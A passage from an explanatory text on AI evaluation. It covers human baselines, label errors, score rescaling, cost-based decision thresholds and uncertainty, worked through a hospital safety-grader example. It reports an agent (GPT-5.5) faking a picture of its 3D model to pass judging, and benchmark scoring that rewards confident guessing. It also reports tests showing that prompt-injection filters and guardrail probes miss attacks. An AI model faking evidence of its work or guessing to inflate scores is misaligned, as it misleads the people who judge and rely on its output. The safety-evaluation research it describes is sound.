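People use "human level" to mean the average score of some group, the score of the best experts or a panel, or the highest score that the labels allow. These scores can differ widely, so calling 97.6% the human level on this test would be ambiguous.

Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote on every question, the majority is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 88% is better than the average person but worse than the panel, so "beats humans" and "falls short of humans" are both accurate. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting, but the choice between an average and a majority vote still matters. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found both kinds of human score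 in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tests. SuperGLUE averages individual scores on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but uses majority votes among five people on the test of whether one text implies another.

The company can calculate three human agreement rates from its own data. The two panel clinicians agreed with each other on 96% of the answers. They agreed with the panel's final verdicts 98% of the time on average, because the adjudicator sided with one of them on each of the 40 disputed answers. That rate is biased upward, since the two clinicians helped set the verdicts. The outside clinician agreed with the panel 97.6% of the time, which is a fairer estimate of how one clinician compares with a panel, but the company would have to test several clinicians to learn how much they vary.

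### The ceiling set by wrong labels

If 50 of a test's 1,000 labels are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A higher score suggests that the system has learned the errors. To score 97%, for example, it must match at least 20 of the wrong labels. It may have seen the labels in training, or learned from people who make the same mistakes as the labellers.

This reasoning requires a good estimate of the error rate, which evaluators usually get by checking a sample of labels. If they find 10 wrong labels among 200, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3% to 9%. The ceiling could then be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, so a score of 97% would prove little.

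Comparing a system's scores on clear and doubtful items is more direct. In 2019 Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman looked at the items in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, on which all five annotators agreed. According to Declerck and colleagues, using only these items shifted the difference between human and system scores in people's favour by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on the clear items than on the whole test. A system that understood the task should score higher on clear items, so the drop suggests that the systems had learned quirks of the labels.

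When the cases that matter are rare, a few wrong labels can lower the ceiling on recall much more than on accuracy. Suppose the company's panel labelled 10 unsafe answers as safe and 10 safe answers as unsafe. These errors make up 2% of the labels, so a perfect grader would score 98% on accuracy. But 10 of the panel's 50 "unsafe" answers are really safe, and a perfect grader wouldn't flag them. Its measured recall would be 80%, the same as the company's grader. The outside clinician's 90% would be above this ceiling, which is possible only if the clinician also flagged at least five of the safe answers that the panel mislabelled. That could easily happen if the clinician and the panel had similar training.

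### Tasks with no single right answer

Two people can write different summaries of an article that are equally good. For such tasks, evaluators can estimate a human-against-human ceiling by scoring each person's answer against the other people's answers, as if a system had produced it, and averaging the results. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, used a simpler version. Several people marked the passage that answered each question, and the researchers scored only one person's choice against the others'. Declerck and colleagues think this probably underestimated how well people do.

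A comparison between a system and people is unfair if the system has more reference answers to match. Suppose a question has three equally good answers, three people each pick one at random, and an answer counts as correct if it matches any of the reference answers. Each person is scored against the other two people's answers and succeeds 56% of the time. A system that behaves exactly like a person but is scored against all three people's answers succeeds 70% of the time. It seems to beat people only because it has an extra answer to match.

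A program can beat even a fair human-against-human score, so that score isn't a true ceiling. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, two random people agree 52% of the time. A program that always answers A agrees with a random person 60% of the time, because it never gives the less common answer.

This matters most when a system should reproduce variety as well as typical answers. In their Lithuanian survey study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that language models' answers varied less than real people's. The standard deviation within one simulated person's answers averaged 0.79 points on the response scale, compared with 1.19 for real people. A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from the human ones almost perfectly. Measuring agreement with a typical person would have missed this, which is a good reason to compare whole groups of answers, as the study did.

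### Testing people fairly

People's scores depend on the test conditions, just as AI systems' scores do. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for questions about images. The researchers took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, gave each one two possible answers, and tested people under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant wanted, and the question came either before or after the image.

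People got 66.9% of the questions right when they glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited time to view the image. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. The second condition is the fairer comparison for most purposes because it is closer to how people normally answer such questions and to how evaluators test models.

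But 81.0% is not the limit of human ability either. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people in the slower condition averaged 60.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The published human score is 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and different answer formats, but much of the gap is probably because participants saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom when details matter, or stating that the display limited their scores. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options. When they restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

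Few benchmark developers report enough detail for readers to judge whether a comparison with human performance was fair. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. The original tests may still have been careful, even where the papers left out these details.

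Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at a wider range of AI evaluations. They drew on measurement theory and earlier research on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist, used it to review 115 baselines, and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

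*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, is a good guide to what to document. It says developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and their results. Developers should also explain any differences between the human test and the AI's test. Declerck and colleagues add pay, training, instructions and the rule for combining people's answers to the list, and ask researchers to publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the score.

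The company should therefore recruit several clinicians with the background the job requires and give them the same instructions as the grader. If the grader can look up a medicine's safety leaflet, the clinicians should be able to as well. They also need enough paid time to read 1,000 answers properly, since rushed clinicians would make the grader look better than it is.

### A superhuman claim re-examined

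By early 2023, the leading systems had beaten the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and some people concluded that AI had surpassed humans at understanding language. Declerck and colleagues examined how the benchmark's creators had obtained the human scores.

On most tasks, people had answered only a small part of the test. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the systems answered 3,245 questions and people answered 100. People scored 89.0% and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. But the 95% interval for 89 correct answers out of 100 runs from about 81% to 94%. That range includes the system's score, so BoolQ alone was poor evidence that the system had overtaken people.

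Low pay may also have affected the results. People earned an average of $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a reading test on which the systems clearly outscored them. The pay for another reading test, MultiRC, is unknown, and people got about 18% of its true-or-false judgements wrong.

Some of those "mistakes" were probably correct. One MultiRC question asks what affects changes in an object's motion. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a careful reader will be marked wrong on one of them. Other items are ambiguous. In the word-meaning task, the answer key marks "line" as having the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". When the researchers asked 25 people at a language technology conference, 11 agreed with the key and 14 did not.

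Declerck and colleagues concluded that these comparisons gave no real evidence of superhuman ability, but added that they didn't show people to be better either. The systems were specialised models that are now long out of date, so the case is a warning about weak baselines and has no bearing on how current models compare with people.

### Rescaling a score

Once evaluators have a trivial baseline and a human score or label ceiling, they can put results from different tests on a common scale:

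rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the system did no better than the trivial strategy, and 1 means it matched the chosen ceiling. This scale can be useful for comparing tests that have different guessing rates. With a ceiling of 100%, a raw score of 60% becomes 0.47 on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%, but only 0.20 on a yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 50%.

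The rescaled score can be very misleading if the floor or ceiling is badly chosen or poorly measured. On accuracy, the company's floor is the silent program's 95% and the outside clinician's score is 97.6%, so the grader's 94% becomes −0.38. On Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, the floor is 0, the clinician scores 0.88 and the grader 0.75, so the grader's rescaled score is 0.85. Depending on the metric, someone could describe the same grader as having "85% of human performance" or as worse than useless. The accuracy version is also unstable because the floor and ceiling are only 2.6 points apart. Five more correct verdicts would raise the grader's rescaled score by 0.19.

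The survey study shows how much the choice of floor matters. The best language model covered 84% of the distance from the simplest statistical baseline to the same people's real answers. With the strongest baseline as the floor, the model's rescaled score is −0.16, because that baseline scored slightly higher than the model.

An uncertain ceiling causes a similar problem. To adjust for over-strict maintainers, METR rescales scores using zero as the floor and the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human-written code as the ceiling. Because that rate came from only 47 changes, the adjusted score of a model at 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even ignoring uncertainty about the model's own rate. Anyone who publishes a rescaled score should also publish the raw score and both ends of the scale, with their intervals.

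### When systems surpass the people who wrote the labels

When a system is more accurate than its human labellers, their errors can lower its score, just as a weak model grader's errors can. The score may stop rising even though the system is still improving, and people who make the same errors as the labellers may appear to outperform it.

Evaluators can raise the ceiling by getting labels from a panel of stronger experts. The company could send specialists in drug interactions the disputed answers and a random sample of undisputed ones, without saying who had flagged what. This doesn't help with dangers that most specialists would also miss.

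Some answers can be checked even when no human could have found them. Finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. A computer can also check every step of a formal mathematical proof. The company can check some medical answers this way, such as whether a dose is above the licensed maximum, but not whether the advice suits a patient with several illnesses.

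For work that has no checkable answer, evaluators can compare the system's results with what a professional was paid to produce. A judge must be able to recognise whether the work is good enough, but doesn't have to be able to do it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects worth more than $140,000 in total, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished product. Three judges compare an AI agent's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority of the judges decide that the client would.

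When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the benchmark with Scale AI. In November 2026 the best rate reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With about 240 projects, the 95% intervals are roughly 1% to 5% for the first score and 35% to 48% for the latest, so luck can't explain the rise.

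Better models explain only part of the increase. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work. This is a sensible way to find out what AI can do with good support, but the 2.5% and the later scores therefore come from different conditions.

Human parity on automation rate is probably below 100%, because a second professional wouldn't match the first on every project. Suppose two freelancers are equally good, judges rate a third of their projects as ties, and each freelancer wins half of the rest. Each would then have an "automation rate" of 67% against the other. A rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that the model is 41% as good as a professional. Finding the rate that represents parity would require a second professional to complete the same projects. The professionals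 in the comparison were also experienced. They had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, and they chose which of their past work to offer.

The reliability of the judges is worth rechecking now that agents succeed more often. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI products in that study were failures. If two judges each accepted a random 4% of products, they would still agree 92% of the time. The high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well judges recognise a success. Judges also spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison on average, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as AI products became more complex.

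Replacing the human judges with an AI model would probably be worse. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match the human acceptance rate on older agents, then tried it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The automated judge did rank the agents in nearly the right order, so it could still help track relative progress.

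Matching a freelancer on many single projects doesn't show that a model can do a job, because the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, instead tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the employee standard.

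### Are people the right yardstick?

Some decisions don't depend on how the grader compares with people. The harm to patients depends on how many unsafe answers reach them, whether or not a clinician would have caught more. An engineer choosing between two versions of the grader only needs to know which is better. No clinician can read everything the chatbot writes, so for most answers the realistic alternative to the grader is no check at all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers leave out a human baseline if they explain why it would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point.

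Someone choosing between a person and a system needs to compare the two. If a hospital wants every message to patients checked, a grader that misses 20% of dangers would be an improvement on a hurried clinician who misses 30%, even if 20% may sound unacceptable. A fixed safety target can't settle that choice when neither option meets it, and neither can a comparison with earlier AI systems. Hong and colleagues argue that many benchmarks are better suited to measuring progress over past AI than to comparing AI with people.

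The best human baseline depends on the decision. To claim that a system exceeds human ability, evaluators should test skilled people who have good tools and plenty of time. To decide who will check messages in a hospital, they should test clinicians in ordinary working conditions, including the end of a long shift. The outside clinician's 90% recall came from a special test and may be higher than the hospital would get in practice.

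The hospital could also use the grader and the outside clinician together. They would catch between 45 and 50 of the 50 unsafe answers and raise between 50 and 69 false alarms. The exact numbers depend on whether they make the same mistakes, which can't be worked out from their separate scores. In the image study, Kang and colleagues found that each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when people could read the question first and look for as long as they liked. The company should therefore keep the clinician's and the grader's verdicts on every answer to see whether one catches unsafe answers that the other misses.

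## Decision thresholds: tying a score to the cost of errors

If the hospital adds the outside clinician to the grader, it will catch more unsafe answers but probably raise more false alarms. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many times worse it is to miss an unsafe answer than to raise a false alarm. The same ratio determines how likely it must be that an answer is unsafe before the grader should flag it.

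### From costs to a threshold

Suppose the grader gives each answer a probability p of being unsafe. Let B be the cost of missing an unsafe answer and C the cost of a false alarm. Flagging an answer costs C if it turns out to be safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Passing it costs B if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is p × B. Flagging is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × C < p × B

Solving for p gives the decision threshold t, above which the company should flag:

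p > t, where t = C / (B + C)

It follows that t / (1 − t) = C / B. At a threshold of 10%, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 50% they are equally bad.

B should be the harm avoided minus the cost of review, because a clinician has to read correctly flagged answers too. If an unsafe answer does $100 of harm and a review costs $10, catching it saves $90, so B is 90, C is 10 and t is 10%.

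Clinicians can rarely put a dollar value on harm, but they only need to supply the ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. The company could ask its clinicians how many flagged answers they would read to find one that is unsafe. The BMJ paper *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* also suggests working out the ratio by asking about common medical practice.

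### The costs behind familiar metrics

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That is why a program that never flags anything can beat the company's grader on accuracy. Few people would weigh the two errors equally for medical advice.

F1 also implies a cost ratio, but it is harder to see. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the formula is:

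F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged answers plus the number of unsafe ones. Flagging one more answer, with probability p of being unsafe, adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The company's grader has an F1 of 57%, so the threshold is about 29%, which implies that a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For a weaker grader with an F1 of 20%, the threshold would be 10%, implying that a miss is nine times as bad. But the harm to patients is the same whichever grader the company uses. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, calls maximizing F1 a pragmatic way to choose a threshold when the impact of errors is unknown. However, choosing it this way also sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm, without anyone having considered that ratio.

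The area under the ROC curve (AUC) requires no threshold, but it can still imply assumptions about the cost of errors. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random unsafe answer scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated scores, AUC is equivalent to averaging a model's losses over many cost ratios, weighted by how often the model gives each score. Comparing two models by AUC can therefore mean applying different costs to each. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that this lets a model trained to predict outcomes determine how much each error matters. They consider AUC more suitable when people can act on only a limited number of cases and that number varies.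 For example, if clinicians can read only the most suspicious answers each day, the order of the answers matters more than their exact probabilities.

A good AUC also doesn't show that a system will make good decisions. If the grader divided all its probabilities by ten, the order of the answers and the AUC would stay the same, but an answer with a 40% chance of being unsafe would now get 4% and pass. Vickers and colleagues use this example for cancer risk. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar problem in small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although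 the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058.

### Net benefit

Once the company has chosen t, it can combine both kinds of error in one score. Net benefit is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms weighted by C / B, per case examined:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the grader's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.050 × 1/9, or 0.034. This is as good as catching 34 unsafe answers per 1,000 with no false alarms. The table compares the grader with the outside clinician and the two simplest policies.

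| Threshold | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Grader | Outside clinician | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 times | 0.034 | 0.043 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 50% | Equal | −0.010 | 0.026 | −0.900 | 0 |

The grader beats both simple policies only for thresholds between about 1.1% and 44.4%. Of the answers it flags, 44.4% are unsafe, so at a higher threshold even a flagged answer isn't risky enough to act on. Of the answers it passes, 1.1% are unsafe, so at a lower threshold the clinicians should read those as well. The grader is therefore worth using if a miss is between 1.25 and 90 times as bad as a false alarm.

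The clinician does better at all three thresholds, but the table leaves out the cost of reading 1,000 answers. To account for such a cost, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many cases you would be willing to test with a perfect test to find one true case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the company would pay for at most 50 readings per unsafe answer found, it would subtract 0.02. At a 10% threshold, this lowers the clinician's net benefit to 0.023, below the grader's 0.034, assuming the grader costs almost nothing to run. At that threshold, the clinician is the better choice only if the company would pay for more than about 118 readings per unsafe answer found.

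### When unsafe answers become rarer

Suppose the company improves its chatbot until only 0.5% of answers are unsafe, a tenth of the original rate, and the grader keeps the same recall and false-positive rate. In 1,000 answers, the grader now catches four of the five unsafe ones and raises about 52 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the grader's net benefit is 0.004 − 0.052 × 1/9, or about −0.002, so the company would do better to switch the grader off. Youden's J is still 0.75, because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe answers are.

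The grader is now useful only for thresholds between about 0.1% and 7.1%. Both limits have fallen with the base rate, the share of all answers that are unsafe. The company could flag only the highest-scoring answers, but it would first have to recalculate the probabilities for the new base rate. A grader tested on a batch that is half unsafe, a common way to collect enough unsafe examples, needs the same correction before anyone uses its probabilities on ordinary traffic.

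Rare harms also complicate the decision to release a system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change people's beliefs. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful replies, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, barely distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%. If releasing the more dangerous system would be nine times as bad as delaying the safer one, a company would need to get that probability below 10% before release, which would take about 4,400 independent prompts without a harmful reply.

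### Decision curves

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin's *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006) introduced a way to compare systems without first agreeing on a single threshold. It plots net benefit against the threshold for each system, and for the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. Its example is whether to remove the tips of the seminal vesicles during prostate cancer surgery. According to *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, surgeons can leave the tips in place to protect continence, but the cancer may return if it has already spread there. They must decide before the operation, using a predicted probability of spread.

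Vickers and colleagues use an invented study of men whose blood tests suggest possible prostate cancer to explain how to read the curves. Ten per cent of the men have a dangerous form. A prediction model has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone, biopsying no one or using a simpler test, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. The curves stop at 20% because no reasonable doctor or patient would require a higher risk before a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any dangerous cancers. Because the model has the highest net benefit at both 5% and 15%, doctors who disagree about which of those thresholds to use can still agree to use the model. If two curves cross within the plausible range, the choice depends on who is right about how harmful each kind of error is.

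Vickers and colleagues give statistical significance little weight in this choice. They compare it to choosing between two bus routes, where a traveller should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't significant. This is good advice for someone who must choose now between options that cost the same. The uncertainty matters more for a company that could collect more labels first or would have to pay to switch systems.

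### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A threshold of 10% makes sense only if about 10% of the answers given a 10% probability of being unsafe are unsafe. Probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies at every level. Calibration alone is not enough, because a grader that gave all 1,000 original answers a probability of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish the unsafe answers from the safe ones.

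Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If an answer's true probability is p and the grader reports q, the expected penalty is:

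p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the result doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Log loss, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

Brier scores are hard to interpret when the cases that matter are rare. On the company's data, assigning every answer a probability of 5% would score 0.0475, and assigning every answer 0% would score 0.0500. Both look close to a perfect score, which is 0.

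### When people disagree about the threshold

In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score doesn't show whether a medical test is useful, because it gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would consider. They preferred net benefit at plausible thresholds, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. Defenders of the Brier score could reply that net benefit is calculated at only one threshold at a time, and people often don't know which one is right.

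Flores and colleagues reconcile the two by expressing both in terms of regret, the cost of a system's errors compared with perfect decisions. They scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the best threshold for calibrated probabilities:

regret = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

At c = 10%, the company's grader has a regret of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.014. The familiar metrics follow from this quantity:

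- Accuracy is 1 minus twice the regret at c = 50%, which gives the grader's 94%.
- Net benefit is the share of unsafe answers minus regret / (1 − c), which gives 0.05 − 0.014 / 0.9, or 0.034.
- The Brier score is twice the average regret over all values of c from 0 to 100%, if people use c as the threshold each time.

Half of the Brier score's weight therefore goes to values of c above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. This supports the 2017 objection but also suggests averaging only over a plausible range from a to b. Flores and colleagues do this by raising every probability below a to a and lowering every probability above b to b. Differences outside the range can't change a decision at any threshold within it. They then calculate the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by b − a. The result is twice the average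 regret over the range.

If the company's clinicians agree only that the threshold should be between 5% and 20%, the company can still choose between the options by comparing their average regret over that range. This is 0.015 for the grader, 0.007 for the outside clinician, 0.044 for flagging nothing and 0.119 for flagging everything.

When Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 analysis, their bounded Brier score ranked the tests much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did. They still object to averaging net benefit, because the average gives every true positive the same value even if patients disagree about the burden of treatment. This often makes little difference in practice, because the weights that the two averages give a threshold c differ by a factor of 1 / (1 − c), which rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 between 5% and 20%. Net benefit seems the natural choice when people know the threshold,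 and the bounded score when they know only a range.

A breast-cancer example from Flores and colleagues shows that the range of thresholds considered can change which model looks best. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is high enough, but recommended thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, including one trained with a focus on decisions at 2%. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but its average regret between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% lower than theirs. The example uses only one dataset, and none of the models was good at ranking patients, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61.

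Few researchers evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers on yes-or-no classifiers, more than half of those at ICML (a leading machine-learning conference) and FAccT (a fairness conference) used accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules, and fewer than 5% did at ICML. AUC was the most common metric at CHIL (a health conference). The study's error bars account for sampling error but not for the language model's mistakes, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

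### Questions a system can decline to answer

For each question, a chatbot also decides whether to answer or say "I don't know". Most benchmarks score that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring encourages developers to build models that state falsehoods confidently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

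Their remedy is an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

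Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. To reduce false answers, they had each model answer every question twice and say "I don't know" if its two answers disagreed. The table shows each model's average score without and with this method.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
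| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method reduced wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When wrong answers were penalized, it improved every score. The penalty itself explains this reversal, because the method also helped when the researchers applied a 1-point penalty without telling the models. Telling the models the scoring rule had a separate effect, because they could adapt to it. Without the method, GPT-5's penalized score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told about the penalty, and Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that guessing was free. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models knew the rule but still scored below zero without the method, which is worse than a program that always replies "I don't know"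 would have scored.

The ranking of two smaller models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points, which corresponds to a threshold of under 8%.

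Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on tests that state their scoring rule and still guess too readily in ordinary conversation. Evaluators therefore also need tests that don't state the rule, with penalties that suit the intended use.

### A test of safety filters

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read. The researchers fixed all prompts, calibration settings and working thresholds before testing the filters on 47,611 new examples. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, had the highest AUC (0.897), followed by Jev (0.871), a commercial model that returns probabilities for decisions.

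The filters made poor decisions, even though these AUCs look respectable. At the default threshold of 50%, Jev missed 64.9% of attacks and GPT-5.5 missed 17.1%. With false alarms limited to 1%, Jev caught only 12.5% of attacks, and GPT-5.5, which had the better AUC, caught 8.4%. Calibrating another filter, Prompt Guard 2, on separate examples made its probabilities less extreme but didn't change the order of its scores or any decision at 50%, so it still missed more than 90% of attacks.

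Lan and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. The combined systems missed 1% of attacks or fewer only when GPT-5.5 reviewed more than 91.8% of all inputs, and they then blocked at least 40% of harmless inputs. With illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, the combined systems cost about 1.35 to 1.39 per input.

The trivial policy of blocking every input does far better on this test. It would miss no attacks, and because 88.2% of the examples were attacks, it would cost only 0.12 per input. If attacks were 1 in 1,000, which is probably closer to ordinary use, blocking everything would cost about 1.00 per input and allowing everything only 0.10. The combined systems would still do worse than allowing everything, because blocking 40% of harmless inputs costs about 0.40 by itself. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their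 costs and calibration results to real deployments, and this calculation supports the warning.

Some evaluators limit false alarms instead of estimating costs. *Gate AI* (2026) chooses the threshold with the best F1 among those that flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs, because operators report that people start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to enforce such a limit using labelled examples. To keep the average false-positive rate at or below 5%, the company could choose the most sensitive threshold that raises at most 46 false alarms on its 950 safe answers. The method allows 46 instead of 47 to correct for the limited sample. It guarantees the 5% limit only if the labelled answers come from the same distribution as future ones. It doesn't limit missed dangers, so the company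 would still have to check how many the grader misses at that threshold.

### Evidence that a threshold suits its use

A company that publishes a threshold should say who decided how to weigh misses against false alarms. False alarms mostly take up the company's time, while misses mostly hurt patients, so engineers who set the threshold alone might choose one that is too high. The company should ask clinicians and patients for a range of relative weights before anyone sees the results, then publish the range and the reasons for it.

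It should also say when it fixed the threshold, since tuning a threshold on the test labels makes the result look too good. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) chose a threshold that refused no more than 10% of harmless prompts in one part of their data. The same threshold refused 14% in the other part. That part had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain the gap, which is another reason to test a threshold on more data before relying on it. Given Shire and Kim's result, the company should repeat the test whenever it updates the underlying model.

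Finally, an evaluation should report the base rate in the test and the one expected in use. Readers can then use recall, the false-positive rate and the expected base rate to recalculate the net benefit for their own situation, if the first two stay the same.

A hospital, a novelist and a bank may all use the same model, and a wrong answer harms each of them to a different degree. Developers of general benchmarks therefore have good reason not to set one official threshold, but this doesn't justify reporting accuracy alone, which treats every kind of error as equally serious. They can report results over a range of thresholds, as Flores and colleagues do, or at several stated penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do. If one model leads throughout the range, most users can choose it; otherwise, they need to know where the lead changes.

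Publishing the score and correct label for every item would let users apply their own error costs. They could also give some errors more weight than others of the same type, which a single cost ratio can't do.

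## Stating how uncertain a score is

Every figure the company has calculated for its grader and its chatbot would have been slightly different if the evaluation had been repeated. An interval shows how much a figure could vary, but its width depends on what the evaluator assumes would change in a repeat. If the questions stay the same, only the system's answers can change, whereas if new questions of the same kind are drawn, the figure also depends on which ones happen to be chosen.

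### These questions or questions like them

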